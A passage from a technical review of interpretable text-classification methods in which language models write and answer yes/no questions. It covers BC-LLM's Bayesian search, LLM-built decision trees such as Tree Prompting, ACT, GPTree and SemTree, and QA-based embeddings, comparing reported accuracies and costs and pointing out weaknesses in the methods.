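Feng and colleagues add two criticisms. The prompt fits only a few mistakes, so the language model must guess a general pattern from a small, unusual sample. The system also never revises a question after adding it. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticizes repeated rounds as expensive and instead extracts all its features in a single step.

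Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) also add concepts one at a time, but they use a small language model and don't need a large one to label the texts. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) turns errors, such as pairs of cases that the model ranked in the wrong order, into written instructions for the next round. The search found good features much faster with this feedback than without it.

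### Finding the numbers first and the sentence afterwards

Most machine-learning systems improve by gradient descent, which slightly changes each number in a model to reduce the error. This method doesn't work on questions, because there is no small step from "Is the text about sports?" to "Is the text set in Japan?"

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, get around the problem by temporarily replacing each question with a vector. If e(x) is the embedding of text x and v is a vector of the same length, they use the approximation

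answer for text x ≈ v · e(x)

The dot product on the right multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions. Gradient descent can now adjust v until the dot products help to predict the outcome. This gives the model a useful feature, but not yet a description of that feature in words.

To put a fitted vector into words, the researchers sort a sample of texts by their dot products with it and give the sorted list to a language model, which suggests descriptions of the texts near the end. If match reports and transfer news come last, it may suggest "is about sports". An answering model then checks each description against the texts. The system keeps the five descriptions whose answers correlate best with the dot products, and picks the one that gives the best fit. It then repeatedly removes the least useful question,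 fits a new vector in its place and looks for a new question.

The researchers tested this on problems with a known solution. One dataset had 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language, and the system had to recover those properties. They scored the match by F1, which is like the F0.5 used for founders but gives precision and recall equal weight. A language model that only proposed properties from sample texts scored 0.51, and the full method scored 0.73. Most of the gain came from repeatedly replacing questions, since the method scored 0.58 without that step and 0.68 without the vectors.

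The sentence can be a poor match for the property it should describe. In a test on encyclopedia entries, the method's closest match for "artist" was "music", with an F1 of 0.37. The method also depends on the embeddings, since gradient descent can't find a property they don't represent. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow, because it needs many calls to check the candidates, and that some of its questions are redundant.

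*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a later method by Movva and colleagues that works in the same order. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a small number of active features. A penalised regression picks the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model then puts them into words.

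### BC-LLM: proposing questions and testing them

Feng and colleagues call their method BC-LLM, for Bayesian concept bottleneck models with LLM priors. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes what is plausible before anyone looks at the data, and a posterior distribution describes what is plausible afterwards. In BC-LLM, the unknown quantity is the list of questions. The method moves from list to list rather than settling on one, and is meant to spend the most time on the lists that the data support best.

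The analyst decides in advance how many questions, K, the model should have. BC-LLM then works as follows:

1. **Extract key phrases.** A language model summarises each text in short phrases, such as "diabetes". A penalised logistic regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns them into K starting questions.
2. **Drop one question.** BC-LLM removes one question from the list and picks a random half of the texts. On this half it fits a regression to the key phrases and the answers to the remaining questions, which shows which phrases add something new.
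3. **Propose replacements.** The language model receives the most useful phrases and writes ten candidate questions, with a probability for each. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" it might produce "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
4. **Collect the answers.** The answering model answers all ten candidates for every text, using one call per text. It gives hard answers in most cases, and a probability when it is unsure.
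5. **Accept or reject.** BC-LLM compares a candidate with the dropped question on the other half of the texts, and keeps one of them.

The method then repeats the last four steps for the next question on the list. After going through all K questions, it starts another cycle. Feng and colleagues used five cycles in their experiments.

### The acceptance ratio

Call the half of the texts that informed the proposal A and the other half B, and write y for the outcomes. With a single candidate, BC-LLM accepts it with probability

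α = min{ 1, p(y_B | y_A, new list) / p(y_B | y_A, old list) }

Each term in the fraction is the probability that a model gives to the real outcomes in B after learning its weights from A. (Strictly, it is this probability averaged over all plausible weights, and BC-LLM approximates that average.) BC-LLM always accepts the new list if it predicts B at least as well as the old one, and sometimes accepts it even if it predicts B worse. Accepting a worse list helps the search escape from a list that no single replacement would improve.

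For example, suppose B contains 100 patients, and the logarithm of the probability is −56 for the old list and −58 for the new one. The ratio is e^(−2), so BC-LLM accepts the new list 14% of the time. With 1,000 patients and the same average difference per patient, the ratio would be e^(−20), or about two in a billion, so BC-LLM is less likely to accept a worse question when it has more data.

When there are ten candidates, BC-LLM draws one at random, favouring those that predict B well and that the language model rated as likely. It then uses a similar ratio, involving all ten, to determine whether the chosen candidate replaces the old question.

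### Why half the data stays out of the prompt

The formula is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a posterior distribution. The rule compares how plausible the new and old lists are given all the data, and corrects for how often the proposer would suggest each. Feng and colleagues use the rule to explain why two simpler designs fail.

In one of these designs, the language model proposes questions from general knowledge, without seeing any data. The procedure is valid because all the data can then be used to judge the proposals. But most of the proposals are irrelevant, and BC-LLM would have to answer each one for every text before rejecting it.

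In the other design, the language model receives all the data. If its proposals already reflect the data perfectly, the correction cancels the comparison, so the ratio is always 1 and the algorithm accepts every proposal, including bad ones. That would be justified only if language models updated on data exactly as probability theory requires, and Feng and colleagues cite research showing that they don't, especially with larger samples.

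Showing the language model half the data gives it evidence for proposing questions and leaves the other half for testing them. A question prompted by a fluke in A, such as the founders who had worked in Norway, predicts nothing in B and will usually lose to any question with real predictive value. Feng and colleagues found that an even split worked well. When the language model gets less data, its proposals are more varied but less relevant.

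*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a related method that revises written hypotheses, lacks this protection. It shows the language model the errors on a batch of data, then uses the same batch to decide whether to accept the revision, so a hypothesis that fits the batch by luck has an advantage.

BC-LLM draws a new split of the texts for every replacement, so over time every text influences which questions are kept. An unbiased estimate of accuracy therefore still requires a separate test set, which Feng and colleagues used.

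### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that BC-LLM finds the best questions if it has enough data. To define "best", they give each list c a score:

L(c) = max over θ of E[ log p(Y | X, θ, c) ]

The score of a list c is the average log probability that a logistic regression would give to the true outcomes if it used the answers to the questions in c and had the best possible weights θ. According to the theorem, the long-run share of time that BC-LLM spends on the highest-scoring list approaches 100% as the number of texts grows. This holds even if the language model's prior probabilities are poor or inconsistent, and even if the outcome doesn't follow a logistic regression.

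The main assumptions are:

- The texts are independent draws from the same population.
- One list is the best, whatever the order of its questions, and it beats every other list by some fixed margin.
- Whatever else is on the list, the language model has at least some minimum chance of proposing a question that belongs on the best list and would improve the current one most.
- The range of questions it might propose doesn't grow too quickly with the amount of data.
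- No column of answers is a near-copy of another column or of a combination of others.

The margin assumption is hard to believe when the number of possible questions is unlimited. "Does the patient smoke?" and "Is the patient a smoker?" will get almost identical answers, so neither can beat the other by much. The third assumption matters more in practice, because if the language model never proposes the right question, more data won't help. The theorem also describes a process that runs indefinitely, whereas the experiments stopped after five cycles.

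Another limit is that the score L(c) depends on the answering model's answers rather than a qualified human's. Suppose the model answers "yes" to "Does the patient smoke?" whenever a note mentions a relative who smokes. The theorem then applies to that faulty column, and the question could even be kept because of the errors, if having a smoker in the family predicts the outcome. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) accurately describes BC-LLM as a method in which data can correct unreliable proposals from a language model, but the data don't correct unreliable answers.

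### Counting the calls

The number of language model calls BC-LLM makes grows in proportion to nTK, where n is the number of texts, T the number of cycles and K the number of questions. With a fixed list of W questions, the number of calls grows in proportion to nW.

With 1,000 texts, five questions and five cycles, BC-LLM makes 25 replacement attempts. Each attempt takes one call per text, which comes to 25,000 calls. Extracting the key phrases and answering the starting questions adds a few thousand more. Asking a fixed list of 1,000 questions one at a time would take a million calls, about 40 times as many.

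However, most of that reduction comes from putting ten questions in each call. A fixed list could do the same, and would then need 100,000 calls, about four times as many as BC-LLM. BC-LLM also tries more questions than the formula suggests. Twenty-five attempts with ten candidates each make 250 questions, slightly more than the 240 that Griffin and colleagues started with. So BC-LLM needs fewer calls than a fixed list of a thousand questions, but not fewer than one of a few hundred. At that size, its advantage is a better choice of questions, because each batch is based on what the current model is missing. BC-LLM has to run its attempts one after another, while the calls for a fixed list can all run at once. Feng and colleagues report that one attempt takes less than a minute for text.

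### Telling birds apart

The bird experiment used photographs, since a model can answer questions about images as well as text. Feng and colleagues grouped the 200 species in a standard dataset into families, which gave 37 tasks. In each task, the model had to tell apart the species of one family using four to ten questions. They also hid the species names from the language model and told it only to find questions that predict a label Y, so that it could not rely on prior knowledge of birds.

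They compared BC-LLM with several alternatives. One was ResNet, a conventional image network in which they retrained only the last layer. Another used 312 features that people had chosen and labelled. The rest used questions from a language model: a single round of questions based on key phrases, a fixed list of 370 questions, and a boosting method similar to that of Ludan and colleagues. The table shows the share of birds each method identified correctly, with 95% intervals, when either GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote and answered the questions.

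| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.680 (0.614–0.747) | 0.665 (0.593–0.736) |
| ResNet | 0.664 (0.613–0.716) | – |
| Human-made features | 0.658 (0.591–0.725) | – |
| One round of questions | 0.640 (0.573–0.707) | 0.583 (0.517–0.648) |
| Fixed list of 370 questions | 0.555 (0.488–0.623) | – |
| Boosting | 0.538 (0.463–0.614) | 0.640 (0.568–0.712) |

BC-LLM has the highest average, but its interval overlaps almost completely with those of ResNet and the human-made features. The experiment therefore shows only that a short list of readable questions can roughly match both. ResNet was also a fairly weak baseline, since Feng and colleagues say that it overfitted these small datasets.

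Boosting's results depend heavily on the language model. Boosting was 14 percentage points behind BC-LLM with GPT-4o-mini, but only 2.5 behind with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison isn't quite fair to boosting, because it ran for ten rounds and could add at most one question in each. Ludan and colleagues had used 30 rounds, and BC-LLM had up to 25 attempts with ten candidates each.

Feng and colleagues also tested each model on a species that was missing from its training data. Predictions for such a species should be uncertain, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible labels. It was 0.865 for BC-LLM, 0.663 for the single round of questions and 0.914 for ResNet, though these intervals also overlap.

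### Recovering five known factors

With real outcomes, nobody knows which questions are the right ones. Feng and colleagues therefore took real hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of patient records, and invented the outcome. They calculated it from five facts about each patient, with these weights:

- Unemployed: +4
- Retired: +4
- Drinks alcohol, or used to: +4
- Smokes, or used to: −4
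- Uses recreational drugs: +5

Smoking lowers the invented risk, so general medical knowledge would be a poor guide. The prompts also did not reveal what the outcome was. BC-LLM had to find the factors using 100 to 800 notes, and its model had room for six questions.

With 400 notes, the method predicted new cases as well as a model given the five true questions from the start. It also recovered the true factors better than boosting or a single round of questions did, and its lead in prediction grew with the number of notes.

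This is good evidence that the search works when the signal is strong. The weights are very large by medical standards, since a "yes" on drug use multiplies the odds by e⁵, or almost 150. Real risk factors are much weaker and would take far more notes to find. The researchers were also fairly generous in counting a question as a match if its answers had a correlation above 0.5, in either direction, with those for a true factor. A question about a history of smoking could therefore count as the smoking factor. They checked the matches by hand and found that the questions were always closely related to the true factors.

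### How certain is the list?

Most methods for choosing questions produce a single list without showing how easily it could have been different. This is a problem when lists vary as much as they did in the founder data. BC-LLM keeps the last 20 lists it visited and reports how many of them contain each question. A question that appears in 19 of those lists has stronger support than one that appears in only 3.

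In the simulation, the lists varied a lot with 100 notes and settled on the true factors with 800. Even then, BC-LLM kept switching between versions of the smoking question. Feng and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because the answers to these versions are so similar that the data can't separate them. But it makes the percentages easy to misread. If every list contains one of four versions of the smoking question, and each version appears in a quarter of the lists, smoking can look unimportant even though every list asks about it. The researchers therefore group related questions in a tree diagram before they interpret the percentages.

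The percentages are also rough because they come from only 20 samples, whereas Bayesian methods typically draw thousands. Each list differs from the one before by at most one question, so the 20 lists contain much less information than 20 independent searches would. Feng and colleagues recommend about ten cycles instead of five when the aim is to learn which questions matter.

BC-LLM also uses the kept lists for prediction, by averaging the models built on them. This makes the predictions more cautious, but the result is no longer a single short formula. An analyst who needs one has to pick a single list and lose some of the information about uncertainty.

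### What the held-out half can't catch

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, a simpler search later built by several of the same researchers. HACHI drops the acceptance ratio and replaces a question whenever a candidate scores better on validation data. To show how uncertain the list of questions is, the researchers run the whole search several times from different random starting points and compare the results. Between rounds, doctors and data scientists review the questions and change the instructions. BC-LLM had already helped a hospital improve a readmission model, but without people steering the search in this way.

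One HACHI project predicted which children with a head injury had a brain injury. The first round reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its questions was about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually know about only after a scan, but many of the children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard test of consciousness. The answer depended more on how staff write notes than on the child's condition.

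Validation data could not expose either problem. Holding texts back protects against patterns that arise by chance, but these patterns would have appeared in any split of the data. After the team removed the children who already had scan results and required questions to be about the patient, the AUC fell to 0.90.

In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the original prompts covered only the patient, so the language model never proposed questions about the operation. The team told it to also consider surgical factors, asked for more specific questions and supplied some examples. On patients from a later period, the AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

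## Decision trees that ask a question at each split

A weighted sum gives a question the same effect on every text. This works badly when the importance of one answer depends on another, as in the fake-news judgements that Ludan and colleagues had trouble with. A decision tree can handle such cases. For example, it can place "Did the fever begin after an operation?" only on the branch for patients with a fever.

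A tree also needs fewer answers than a scorecard. A tree three levels deep can contain up to seven questions, but each text needs answers to at most three of them, while a scorecard with seven questions needs all seven answers for every text.

### How the algorithm picks a question

To compare questions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group of texts is. The usual choice is Gini impurity, which comes from CART, a tree-growing algorithm from 1984. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each outcome in the group, then

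Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

*A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) explains Gini impurity as the chance of mislabelling a random text from a group if its label is picked at random according to how common each label is in that group. It is 0 when every text has the same label and 0.5 when two labels are equally common.

Suppose 100 texts include 40 positive ones, and a question divides them as follows:

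| Group | Texts | Positive | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Answer "yes" | 50 | 35 | 0.42 |
| Answer "no" | 50 | 5 | 0.18 |

The impurity after the split is 0.30, the average of the two branches' impurities weighted by branch size. The question reduces impurity by 0.18. At each step, the algorithm chooses the question that reduces impurity the most. It stops splitting when a group is pure or too small, or when the tree reaches a depth limit. The method is greedy, meaning it never goes back to check whether a weaker first question would have led to a better tree.

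Now suppose that the answering model gets a random 10% of the answers wrong in each branch. On average, the five texts that wrongly leave the "yes" branch include 3.5 positive ones, and the five that wrongly join it include 0.5. That leaves 32 positive texts in the "yes" branch and 8 in the "no" branch. Impurity falls only to about 0.365, a reduction of 0.115 instead of 0.18, so the question loses more than a third of its apparent value.

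The loss is this large because, with two outcomes, the reduction depends on the square of the difference between the branches:

reduction = 2 × (share of texts in "yes") × (share in "no") × (p_yes − p_no)²

Here p_yes and p_no are the shares of positive texts in each branch. The errors shrink the difference between them by a fifth, from 60 percentage points to 48. Because the difference is squared, the reduction shrinks by 36%. The tree would now choose a weaker question with a reduction of 0.13 if the model always answered that question correctly. So a tree fitted to a model's actual answers tends to avoid questions that the model answers badly, even when they would be the better questions if answered correctly.

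### Tree Prompting

Morris and colleagues applied this algorithm to language models in 2023. They worked mainly with small models, which often failed at a task when simply told to do it. Each feature is a prompt. The model reads the prompt and the text, and a rule called a verbalizer converts the model's probabilities for the next word into a binary value. For film reviews, the verbalizer might compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", or of "yes" and "no".

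The prompts can come from several sources:

- **Few-shot prompts** consist of labelled examples drawn at random from the training data, followed by the new text.
- **Instruction prompts** are requests written by people, plus paraphrases by GPT-3.5. One tree for the emotions in tweets begins by checking for love and checks for anger further down.
- **Dynamic prompts** are new for each node, or branching point. A language model proposes prompts that might explain the texts there, and the algorithm keeps the one that splits them best. This is expensive, because the search runs again at every node.

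Most of the experiments used few-shot prompts, which the researchers describe as hard to interpret. A node then contains a few random film reviews with their labels, so a reader can't tell what property of a new review it tests or follow the tree's reasoning. Which kind of prompt predicts better depends on the language model. With GPT-2 Small and an average of at most five calls per text, the tree's average score on four datasets was 86.6 with the readable instruction prompts and 73.4 with few-shot prompts. With the larger GPT-J, the best few-shot tree beat the instruction tree on four of five datasets. Instruction prompts also take more work because somebody has to write new ones for each task.

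The main comparison covered 13 datasets. These are the averages for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Calls per text |
|---|---|---|
| One few-shot prompt | 69.7% | 1 |
| Boosting over prompts | 76.1% | 40 |
| Combining the individually best prompts | 80.4% | 40 |
| Single tree | 82.9% | 8.9 |
| Ensemble of trees | 84.0% | 32.3 |

The tree's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer than a quarter of the calls that boosting does. Its lead in accuracy over boosting is mostly due to one dataset with 14 classes, where boosting scored 22.3% and the tree 97.5%. On the other twelve datasets, boosting averages 80.6% and the tree 81.7%.

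Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. For GPT-2 Small, the text gives averages of 44.3% for few-shot prompting and 60.5% for the tree, but the results table gives 45.6% and 66.7%, which agree with the table's rows. The tree results for GPT-2 XL are identical to those for GPT-2 Medium on every dataset, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model's own parameters, was usually more accurate. With GPT-2 Large, the single tree beat fine-tuning on 3 of 11 datasets and the ensemble beat it on 5. The largest gap was on the dataset of emotions in tweets, where fine-tuning reached 81.9% and the single tree 46.4%.

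### ACT: a new question for each group of texts

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, put a plain yes/no question at every node and write it specifically for the texts that reach that node. The name stands for Agentic Classification Tree. At each node, the method works as follows:

1. **Start with a neutral question.** It reads: "Based on the provided example, does it belong to the positive class?"
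2. **Measure the split.** The answering model answers the question for every text at the node, and the algorithm calculates the Gini impurity.
3. **Describe the mistakes.** In each branch, a language model compares up to 50 texts whose label matches the answer with up to 50 whose label doesn't, and describes what distinguishes them.
4. **Revise the question.** A tool called TextGrad turns the descriptions and the impurity into editing instructions, and a language model rewrites the question. The written criticism does the job that a gradient does in ordinary training.
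5. **Repeat and choose.** After a set number of revisions, usually 10 or 20, the algorithm keeps the question with the lowest impurity.

The starting question is deliberately uninformative. The language model isn't told what the positive class is, so it has to find the questions in the data and can't rely on prior assumptions about the task. To keep the tree readable, Grari and colleagues limit it to between two and four levels in their main tests and allow at most two uses of "and" or "or" per question. They also ban words such as "might" and "possibly".

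One example in the paper uses symptom descriptions, half from patients with tuberculosis and half from patients with allergic sinusitis. The neutral question gives an impurity of 0.495, barely below the 0.5 of an unsplit group. The first revision, about "severe systemic symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever", lowers it to 0.470. The next revision mentions only coughing up blood and lowers it to 0.468. Each question separates the two groups only slightly, so the tree needs several.

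The method uses the same training texts to generate each question and to decide whether to keep it. It has no equivalent of the half of the data that BC-LLM keeps out of the prompt, so a question that fits by chance can stay in the tree. This risk grows with depth because the groups of texts get smaller. With 600 training texts, the nodes at the fourth level of a full tree average 75 texts each. On the tuberculosis data, Grari and colleagues saw overfitting with GPT-4.1 Nano when they increased the tree's depth from five levels to six.

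### Where ACT wins and where word counts win

The table shows accuracy on test texts. The figures for ACT and direct prompting are averages over four small language models, with ACT in its best setting. The word-based tree is CART fitted to TF-IDF word features, and RuleFit learns a short list of if-then rules from the same features. BERT was fine-tuned on each task and is not interpretable.

| Task | ACT | Direct prompting | Word-based tree | RuleFit | BERT |
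|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 72.8% | 62.3% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 90.3% |
| Spam emails | 99.0% | 89.4% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to evade a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4% | 84.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Bank customers who leave | 65.2% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 71.7% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 94.1% | 66.8% | 75.2% | 90.2% |

ACT and direct prompting both far outperform the word-based methods on film reviews. The language model can already classify whether a reviewer liked a film, so the tree adds only one percentage point over direct prompting. Bank customers are a better test of the tree, because who will leave a particular bank can't be predicted from general knowledge. Direct prompting performs at chance on this task, and ACT scores 15 points higher, but only two points higher than the word-based tree.

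On tuberculosis, both word-based methods beat ACT on average. ACT scored higher than both with only one of the four small models, GPT-4.1 Mini (82.3%). But on a larger version of the dataset, with 1,994 training texts, the word-based tree reached 85.5% and ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini reached 81.4%. The patient descriptions may suit word counts because they seem to reuse stock phrases. For example, both sample patients in the paper report a heavy pain in the left temple.

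But the word-based models are harder to read. A typical RuleFit condition is that the TF-IDF value of "nasal" is at most 0.238, and some of the word-based trees split on words like "our" and "any". ACT's questions about tuberculosis covered five of the nine symptoms that Grari and colleagues collected from medical sources, including fever and weight loss but not chest pain or loss of appetite.

ACT also performs better when a stronger model answers its questions. On the tuberculosis data, a three-level tree scored 67.2% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 81.8% with the full GPT-4.1, but the cost of building it rose from about $2 to $36.

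ACT's most accurate spam filter was a tree with up to three levels, but emails passed through only 1.14 questions on average. Most emails therefore got their label from the first question, so the model was close to a single well-written prompt.

Grari and colleagues also fitted a tree to a fixed list of concepts that a language model had extracted beforehand. This tree did worse than ACT on all five tasks, scoring 64.7% on tuberculosis and 58.1% on film reviews. The result supports writing the questions during fitting, but the baseline was weak. A tree fitted to any list that included whether the reviewer liked the film should have scored above 90% on the reviews.

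### GPTree

*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) builds a decision tree to classify start-up founders. The work was done at Vela Research, which later produced Rule Forest. GPT-4o-mini summarises what successful founders have in common and proposes up to three questions for each field of a founder's profile. The algorithm keeps the question whose split has the lowest Gini impurity. An expert can then remove or rebuild branches.

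In a sample where 9.9% of founders succeeded, the tree's precision was 37.3%. An expert's changes raised it to 40.8% but lowered recall, so the F0.5 score stayed about the same. The paper's headline precision of 7.8% is the 40.8% scaled down in proportion to a real success rate of 1.9%. This estimate is cautious, because precision would be about 11% if the tree flagged the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders at the lower success rate.

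The results were unstable, though. Before the expert's changes, precision ranged from 19.9% to 51.4% across 20 test runs. The trees could also be up to 18 levels deep, too many for a reader to take in at once.

### How errors add up along a path

A text is certain to reach the right leaf only if the model answers every question on its path correctly. Suppose a path has three questions, and the model answers each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. With five questions, the figure is about 77%. If the errors instead cluster in the same difficult texts, more texts get through without any, and the figure for three questions could be as high as 95%.

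A wrong answer at a split doesn't always change the prediction, since several leaves may predict the same outcome. But later answers can't correct it, because the remaining questions belong to the wrong branch. In a scorecard, a wrong answer changes the count by one, which changes the prediction only for texts right at the threshold. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a test of decisions about text that arrives continuously, uses a scoring rule that reflects how a tree behaves. The whole decision is marked wrong if the answer to the routing question is wrong, but an error in a branch that the decision doesn't use doesn't count.

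The loss can be much larger than this arithmetic suggests. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on identifying images by answering a tree of questions. The model recognised 50.1% of German traffic signs this way, compared with 66.0% when asked directly, even though it had answered 98.2% of the traffic-sign questions correctly in a preliminary check. For handwritten digits, it recognised 34.6% with the tree and 91.5% when asked directly.

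That check was too easy because the prompt named the sign, so it tested what GPT-4o knows about traffic signs, not what it can see in a photograph. The tree also had design faults. A question about pedestrians came before one about pedestrians with a child, so every sign showing a child ended up in the wrong place. A language model wrote these trees and a person edited them, but no algorithm fitted them to the answers. Fitting them might have removed questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer.

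Soft answers can limit the damage by letting the tree follow both branches. In the example with 100 texts, the "yes" branch is 70% positive and the "no" branch 10%. If the soft answer for a new text is 0.6, a hard split sends the text to "yes" and predicts 70%. Following both branches gives 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, which reflects the doubt about the answer.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tests this idea on a two-step task in which a model picks a broad category and then a label within it. On one dataset, an open model called Laya chose the wrong category 596 times, but the wrong label within the right category only 65 times. Weighting all the branches by their probability corrected 106 of these errors and introduced one new error. In a tree, however, this requires answering every question for every text, and a reader no longer has a single path to check.

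### When experts have already drawn the tree

Some professions already use decision trees. The Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC) measures whether autistic children's social communication changes during treatment. Trained coders watch a recording of a child playing and talking with an examiner and work through a flow chart of questions to reach a score from 0 to 5 for each kind of behaviour.

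Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do this from transcripts. They had 326 six-minute segments of recordings and chose two of the flow charts, one for verbal exchanges on a topic and one for echoed or stereotyped speech. The model answered each yes/no question without access to its other answers. The researchers asked each question five times and used the majority answer.

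The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each possible result so rare results count as much as common ones. With Gemma 4 12B, the strongest model overall, balanced accuracy was 33.6% for verbal exchanges, where chance is 14.3%, and 25.9% for echoed speech, where chance is 16.7%. They conclude that the models detect a real signal but can't replace the coders.

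They also scored each question on the segments where the coders' own path through the tree included it. Guessing on a single yes/no question gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Question | Verbal exchanges: segments | Balanced accuracy | Echoed speech: segments | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 84.2% | 326 | 55.3% |
| 2 | 303 | 50.5% | 115 | 57.2% |
| 3 | 22 | 44.4% | 69 | 49.1% |
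| 4 | 281 | 52.0% | 41 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 219 | 66.7% | 34 | 73.5% |
| 6 | 128 | 66.7% | – | – |

Scoring each question separately shows where the model fails, which the final scores alone would not. In the chart for verbal exchanges, the model does well on the first question but no better than guessing on the second, which almost every segment reaches. It scores lowest on the third question, but that score is very uncertain because only 22 segments reach it. In any tree, it is hard to check how well a model answers questions that few cases reach.

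To get a yes on the third question for verbal exchanges, a child must reply to two or more connected questions about one subject. The model answered no in 21 of the 22 cases. In one of those 21, the examiner asked which door to open, the child said "number one", and the examiner asked where number one was. The model didn't count this as one exchange.

Some errors came from the speech recognition software. For example, it turned "A cookie!" into "I'm cookie", which the language model took for an unusual way for the child to refer to itself.

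A fitted tree would probably have dropped the worst of these questions, because random answers don't reduce impurity. The BOSCC chart has to keep them because its questions define what the score means. Anyone who automates an existing procedure likewise has to improve the answers instead of choosing easier questions.

### A tree fits only the model that answered

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) tested what happens when a different model answers the questions in a fitted tree. In its main task, a user asks whether an official rule applies to them. The correct response is to answer yes or no, say that the rule is irrelevant, or say that more information is needed. Each question in the tree allows three answers, including "unknown", which has its own branch.

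The tree got 67.7% of the test cases right with about three questions per case. The same model got 68.2% when asked directly, so the tree provided a readable path with almost no loss of accuracy. But a tree fitted to another model's answers got only 47.9% right when this model answered its questions.

The two models answered very differently. On one question, asked about 5,243 cases, the earlier model answered yes 199 times and never answered unknown, while the later model answered yes 2,156 times and unknown 1,244 times. A new tree, fitted to the later model's answers to 12 starting questions, reached 64.4%. The old tree came from a different pool of 20 questions, so refitting may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a hospital that switches to a new answering model should expect to refit its tree, even if the questions stay the same. Morris and colleagues also found that their trees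 worked best with the model they were built for.

Because the tree is readable, people can find and remove unnecessary questions. Gao and colleagues found two nodes where all three answers led to the same decision. The algorithm can produce such nodes because it favors splits that make groups purer, even when the majority outcome doesn't change. For example, if one branch is 90% positive and the other 60%, both predict "positive". The two nodes added a language model call in 1,786 of the 8,276 test cases, and a reader could delete them without changing any predictions.

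A reader can also split a question that covers too much. One Chinese advertising rule forbids claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim is about children's development. When one question covered the whole rule, the model flagged 42 of 65 product listings, 24 of them wrongly. Asking separately about the claim and the exemption cut the wrong flags to 5, but the tree missed three real violations that the single question had caught. In one of them, the model gave a probability of 0.51 that the exemption applied, although the listing mentioned no child. A reviewer could find that answer, correct it and run the tree again.

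### Trees over tables, and splits written as code

Other systems use a language model to build a tree whose splits are ordinary comparisons on table columns, such as "glucose > 140". In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (2025), the model proposes the thresholds and estimates the probabilities in the Gini formula instead of counting cases. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) has the model write a whole tree of such comparisons for small datasets.

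In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 tools for growing, pruning and testing trees. Each tree took at most ten minutes and $0.30 to build. The trees outperformed a tuned CART tree on 16 of 17 small datasets. A finished tree makes predictions without a language model, and a split such as "glucose > 140" can't be misread.

This approach needs a table as input. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) extends it to raw text by having the language model write each feature as a short program. One of the paper's methods, which resembles ACT, finds the leaf with the most errors and prompts the language model with the path to that leaf and some of the texts there to write new features that would separate them.

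They used these features to distinguish human writing from AI writing and reached an F1 of 98.8, compared with 99.0 for a specialised neural detector. The final predictor combined 500 trees and up to 1,000 features, which is too much for anyone to read in full. But each feature is exact, and one of the most important is the share of quotation marks that are curly instead of straight. AI texts often mixed the two kinds, which human texts almost never did. This difference probably comes from how the texts were produced or collected, and it might not hold elsewhere.

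When information is already in a table, or a few lines of code can extract it, an ordinary split takes less compute than asking a language model a question and gives the same answer every time.

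## Text embeddings made of yes/no answers

A row of answers is also a vector, so it can do the jobs of an ordinary embedding, such as measuring how similar two texts are or finding the document that fits a search. A QA embedding is a vector of this kind. With a list Q of d questions, it represents text x as

v_Q(x) = (a₁, a₂, …, a_d)

where each a is the answer to one question. In an ordinary embedding model, training sets millions of parameters. Here the only thing to learn is which questions to ask.

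Benara and colleagues, who call their method QA-Emb, wanted an embedding from which a linear model could predict brain activity. In the usual squared form of ridge regression, they look for the list Q that makes this quantity smallest:

min over θ of [ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − θᵀv_Q(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖θ‖² ]

Here yᵢ is the recorded brain response to text i, and θ contains the weights on the answers. Ridge regression, which uses only the squared part of the elastic net's penalty, finds the best θ for a given list.

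Finding the best list of questions is much harder, so Benara and colleagues instead have GPT-4 write several hundred and then remove the ones that don't help.

### Predicting the brain's response to stories

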